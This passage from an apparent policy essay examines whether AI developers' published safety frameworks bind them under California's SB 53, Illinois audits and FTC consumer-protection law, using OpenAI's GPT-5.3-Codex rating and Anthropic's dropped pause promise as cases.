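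Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point when he accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. He told Nolan that the law requires very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and its competitors and the cost of security probably mattered more than a $1 million penalty. But legal liability gave it one more reason to remove a promise it might not keep.

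Defenders of the law reply that the ten required subjects limit how empty a framework can be, since a large developer can't leave out thresholds or ignore the risks of internal use. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which several signatories never published a framework. But the law requires only that a company describe its approach to each subject. It doesn't require the threshold to be low enough, the tests to be good or the safeguards to work. A company could set a single threshold far above anything its models could do and still have covered the subject.

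The disclosure duties help more, because a developer that writes a vague standard still has to publish a summary of its results for each model. A reader who sees an 80 per cent refusal rate can judge it without knowing what the company considered sufficient. A company that deletes a number from its standard also has to publish a justification if the change is material. These duties do not stop a company from weakening its commitments, but they make it easier to notice when one does.

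Companies also benefit less from vague wording under consumer-protection law. The FTC asks what a reasonable customer would understand, so a company can't defend a claim by citing a meaning that only it had in mind. If customers reasonably take "safeguards for High capability" to mean that all the listed safeguards are running, a narrower definition in a system card may not correct that impression.

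Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits will test the objection. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test or obtained an approval. But to judge whether the company "sufficiently minimized" a risk, the auditor will have to accept the company's standard, invent another, or report that the promise is too vague to audit. The law includes requirements for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A published finding that a promise is too vague would embarrass the company, and customers or regulators could then ask for a more exact one. If auditors routinely accept the company's own standard, the objection will be largely right.

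### What would settle the question

The most useful case would be a suit by California under SB 53 against a company solely for failing to follow its framework, before anyone had been hurt. GPT-5.3-Codex would suit such a case because nobody disputes the model's High rating, only what OpenAI then had to do. The court would have to decide whether to read the framework as an ordinary reader would or defer to the company's interpretation. It would also have to decide who must prove that a condition such as long-range autonomy was absent, and whether the violation was a single release or every day of internal use.

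If the court adopted the ordinary reading and counted each day as a separate violation, ignoring levels would become expensive. If it deferred to the company whenever the wording was arguable, a framework would be binding only where it was clearly worded, and companies would have a reason to write vaguely. A settlement would show much less about whether levels are binding, unless OpenAI admitted what its framework had required or accepted an order that fixed the meaning for later models.

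California's November suit could settle a narrower question sooner, which is whether OpenAI's assurances about safety were specific enough to mislead. OpenAI may argue that they were too general for anyone to rely on. A ruling against OpenAI on this point would expose every published framework to the same kind of claim, including in states that have no law like SB 53. If California won on public nuisance alone, the court could order OpenAI to contain its models better without deciding whether the company had to keep any promise in its framework.
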